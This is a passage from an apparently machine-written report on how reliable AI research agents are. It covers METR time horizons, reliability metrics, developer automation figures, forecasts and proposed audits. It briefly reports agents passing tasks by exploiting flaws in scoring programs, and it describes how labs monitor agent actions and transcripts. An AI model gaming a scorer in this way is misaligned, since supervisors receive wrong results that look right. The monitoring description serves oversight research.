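Choosing the question, deciding whether the evidence answers it and interpreting the result are the parts of research least like the tasks automated in the historical cases. Agents have also done badly at these parts, as in the audit of Kosmos and the shadow evaluations. The precedents therefore support handing over parts of a project before whole projects. They also suggest that a good record on the parts can create false confidence in the whole. For example, the human reference genome was very accurate letter by letter but had the wrong number of copies of some genes.

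### Whether general systems could move faster

An optimist can reply that the old timescales no longer apply, because researchers in each of these fields built their checks by hand, whereas a general AI system can help build checks in every field at once. It can write test programs, create data with planted effects and attempt thousands of problems with known answers in parallel.

Evidence from mathematics supports this reply. Hales and his colleagues needed more than a decade to formalize the proof of the Kepler conjecture. OpenAI's model reportedly took far less time, about 17 hours, to formalize and verify its Navier–Stokes result, though the two proofs differ in many ways.

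GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, outperformed a physics-based model that had taken decades to develop. It could do so because meteorologists had kept and processed about 40 years of global weather data and already had an accepted way to score forecasts. Developers could probably also test a new system quickly in other fields with large archives of reliable answers, such as records of protein structures or genetic variants.

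Speed helps much less where nobody has the answers yet. An agent can write a thousand tests in an afternoon, but they may all share its misunderstanding of the problem. It also can't shorten a five-year clinical trial by working faster. Ewing and Green could calibrate Phred because they could compare its output with sequences other people had already finished. In much of biology, medicine and social science, researchers would first have to produce trustworthy answers to compare against, and the replication projects described earlier show how slow and expensive that is.

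## How fast reliability is improving and what forecasters expect

Programming tasks have answers that a computer can check, so researchers can measure how quickly agents improve at them. The best-known measure is the time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR collected over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and recorded how long paid, skilled people took to do most of them. An agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%.

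Most headlines use the 50% time horizon, the length of task an agent can complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. But a supervisor can't rely on an agent that fails half the time unless a good check catches the failures. She needs to know how long a task the agent can complete 80% or 99% of the time.

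### From half the time to nearly always

Suppose an agent had the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. The horizon for a success rate p, as a fraction of the 50% horizon, would then be:

ln(p) / ln(0.5)

By this formula, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.014 times the 50% horizon. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but the measured one was 27 minutes.

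The formula goes wrong because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A few impossible tasks can greatly shorten the 80% horizon. If an agent always failed 15% of tasks, however short, and had a constant failure rate on the others, its 80% horizon would be 0.11 of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, that would be 33 minutes, close to the measured figure. Such an agent would have no 99% horizon, because its success rate could never exceed 85%.

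If a supervisor knew in advance which tasks an agent like GPT-5 always completes, she could delegate those and keep the others. Without that knowledge, she has to treat every result as doubtful.

METR does not report a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. Repeating the same tasks wouldn't help, because that measures only how consistently the agent does those tasks. By the rule for clean audits given earlier, an agent would have to complete about 300 different tasks without a failure to show that its failure rate is below 1%.

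Faulty tasks also matter more at this level. If the scoring program wrongly rejected correct answers on 1% of the tasks, a perfect agent would score 99%. The share of faulty tasks can be much higher in real tests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents.

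The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so METR expects the 99% horizon to follow the same trend. In that case, high reliability would come years after 50% reliability on tasks of the same length. The table starts from Opus 4.5's horizons and shows how long each would take to reach 40 hours, or a week's work. The 99% horizon is an estimate from a curve like those METR fits, drawn through the 50% and 80% horizons.

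| Success rate | Starting horizon | Wait if it doubles every 4 months | Wait if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 2.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 99% | about 7 seconds | 4.8 years | 8.4 years |

The last row is very uncertain. The constant-failure formula would give a starting horizon of four minutes instead of seven seconds and shorten the wait to between three and five years. Both calculations fit an assumed curve to data that contain almost no information about 99% success, so neither is a sound basis for a forecast.

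The measure is also reaching its upper limit. According to Anthropic, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Scores also depend increasingly on how testers count cheating. An agent may pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, and several people then decide whether to change the scores. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 runs, ten of them by cheating. Its success rate is 60% if testers count the ten as successes, 50% if they count them as failures, and 56% if they discard them. A supervisor should count them as failures, since she would have received ten wrong results that looked right.

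Even an accurate horizon for software would not apply directly to research. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success that a computer can score. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when scoring covered the overall quality of their work, and it expects horizons to vary enormously between kinds of work. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) used a broader test, in which workers made more than 17,000 evaluations of how AI did on over 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations. They found rapid improvement across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few. If AI improves at research in the same way, a supervisor could relax her checks gradually as the results improve.

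### Average scores and steady behaviour

Average scores on research tasks have risen quickly. CORE-Bench gives an agent the data and code behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later. R&D World reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, scores on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, rose from 24.7% for Claude Fable 5 to 52.6% for Fable 5.1. The standard errors were at most 4.5 points, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the newer model still fails nearly half the test, and an average doesn't show whether it fails the same tasks every time.

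Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured reliability separately from average accuracy. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 26 τ-bench tasks without known errors and on GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. Each agent did every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

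They scored the consistency of an agent's outcomes as the average over all tasks of:

(2p − 1)²

Here p is the agent's success rate on one task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

Over the two years, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. It rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. The parts of reliability changed at different rates:

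| Property | Question | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same outcome when it repeats a task? | Low in all models, with little improvement |
| Robustness to faults | Does it cope with failing tools and changed formats? | Already high in most models |
| Robustness to wording | Does it cope with reworded instructions? | Varies widely, with modest gains in the latest models |
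| Calibration | Does its average confidence match its success rate? | Clearly better |
| Discrimination | Is it more confident when it is right than when it is wrong? | Better on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | Does it keep to the rules, and how bad are its violations? | Far fewer violations in the latest models |

Discrimination, or how well an agent's confidence separates its correct results from its wrong ones, matters most to someone who audits only part of the agent's work. As with Phred's quality scores for DNA, confidence that only matches the average success rate doesn't show which results to recheck. On GAIA, the more open-ended of the two tests, some of the newest models discriminated less well than earlier ones.

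The lack of progress on consistency is less worrying than it looks, because under the formula used, scores are lowest for agents that succeed about half the time. If an agent's success rate on every task rose from 10% to 50%, its consistency score would fall from 0.64 to 0, even though it had become far more useful. At 90%, the score would return to 0.64. The share of tasks that an agent completes on all five attempts would be more informative to a supervisor.

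Rabanser and colleagues also scored how similar agents' actions were from one attempt to the next. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order. A consistent order makes records easier to audit, though the team concedes it may be undesirable in open-ended creative work. A researcher might be glad for an agent to try several routes to an answer, as long as the answers agree.

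These results can be consistent with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, even though it attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. An agent that recovers from a crash halfway through a task can finish longer tasks than before, yet still fail tomorrow at one it completed today.

Neither of the Princeton tests involved original research, and the team used only one set of supporting software for each. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. The Princeton study is still good evidence that accuracy and reliability can improve at different rates, but it can't show how reliable a research agent is today.

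### What the developers count

OpenAI and Anthropic have published measures of how much of their research is done by AI agents. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI announced that September that it had met the target. Its definition of an intern, given earlier, doesn't include a required success rate.

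The intervention rate mentioned earlier is more informative. People stepped in on over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so even with an overall success rate of 80%, agents would have completed fewer than 40% of the tasks without help. The true figure could be higher or lower, because researchers may sometimes have stepped in because they changed their minds, not to correct the agent, and OpenAI used another AI agent to classify the outcomes. High-level planning was still a tiny share of what the agents produced. As eWeek points out, the 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday measure how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

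In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, whereas the company reports that success rates generally rose. Outsiders can't tell which reading is right without seeing which tasks each result covers and how they were scored.

Anthropic's index measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from 0 to 5 from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. At level 5, it works autonomously, with little or no human involvement.

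Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. To get these numbers, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from internal records, such as Slack messages, and sorted them into categories, with 378 in the most detailed breakdown, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude then assigned the levels.

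Level 4 requires a person to approve every output, whereas the supervisor described in this report inspects only a sample. The index also doesn't show how many of Claude's outputs were wrong, or how many errors people caught before approving them. The share of work that Claude leads could double because its results improved or because people became more willing to accept them. Epoch AI calls ratings on its own scale quite subjective.

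Anthropic released figures on how it monitors its agents at the same time. Software checks every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. Mint reports that a second system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and that people see roughly 50 of them. This is a working example of people supervising more agent work than they can read. But the system looks for dangerous behaviour, not research errors, and it sends people the most urgent cases instead of a random sample, so the results can't be used to estimate an error rate.

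No outside group has verified OpenAI's or Anthropic's automation figures, though an earlier review suggests that a check would be worthwhile. In May, METR (2026) examined the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. It also found serious problems with a staff survey in the report, including the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to its own employees', according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. These evaluators could compare a sample of the index's ratings with what happened in the projects.

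### What the forecasts count as success

Of the forecasts here, OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 comes closest to describing the supervisor's role, since people would supervise the system's work on deep learning and AI safety. But OpenAI doesn't specify a maximum error rate or how much of the work people would still check. OpenAI will also judge whether it has met its own target, as it did with the research intern.

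Many other forecasts extend a trend line. According to Epoch AI, *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, extended METR's time horizons to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, as a step towards automating AI research. In an April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. The forecast defines success as exceptional programming ability. Epoch AI objects that forecasters tend to extend whatever is easy to measure. Training a small language model is much easier than coordinating five projects at once, with a million lines of code and no clear criterion for success.

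More than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wrote in a September 2026 paper that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, the magazine Exame reports. If an extrapolation uses 50% horizons, agents would still fail half of those projects at the predicted date. Based on the gaps between the 50% and 80% horizons measured for Opus 4.5, they would reach an 80% success rate one to two years later.

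The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), reports much later dates. In its June 2026 results, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The definition is demanding, since a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

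These dates conflict less than they appear to, because they refer to different achievements. An agent could become reliable enough to supervise in computational chemistry decades before any system outperformed nearly all lawyers and architects. In principle, a system could also outperform most professionals on average and still make rare, confident mistakes that its supervisor could not find. None of the forecasts gives a date when people could safely stop rechecking most of an agent's results.

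### Questions that would measure supervision directly

Forecasters could make predictions about the supervisor's role itself if they had questions with clear answers. Four possible ones, each with a deadline of the end of 2029, are:

- Will an independent team publish an audit of at least 300 randomly chosen findings by one AI research agent, in a field other than mathematics, that puts the share with a wrong main claim below 5% with 95% confidence?
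- Will a randomized trial show that researchers who audit one result in ten let through at most two percentage points more wrong results than researchers who review every step?
- Will the authors of at least 30 unpublished papers grade one agent's work on their own research questions, and judge at least half of it good enough for the conference or journal they had chosen?
- Will an agent's stated confidence allow a supervisor to find 90% of its wrong results by rechecking the 10% it is least sure of?

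The first audit would also have to measure how many errors the auditors miss, for example by mixing in results with known faults. If they caught 80% of the planted errors, they could conclude that the true error rate was below 5% only if they found six or fewer wrong claims among the 300.

Answering the second question would test supervision most directly, but it would also require the most resources. If about 5% of results were wrong under full review, the trial would need roughly 1,500 results in each group to have a good chance of ruling out an increase of two percentage points. Someone would then have to establish which of the 3,000 results were correct. Such a trial is realistic for short computational analyses but not for experiments on animals.

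The third question extends the shadow evaluations, in which the authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat these evaluations on more papers with newer models. Using the same agent and rules for all 30 questions would give a success rate instead of a few striking examples.

Laboratories could answer the fourth question soonest, because they would need only a set of results that people have already checked and a record of the confidence the agent stated beforehand.
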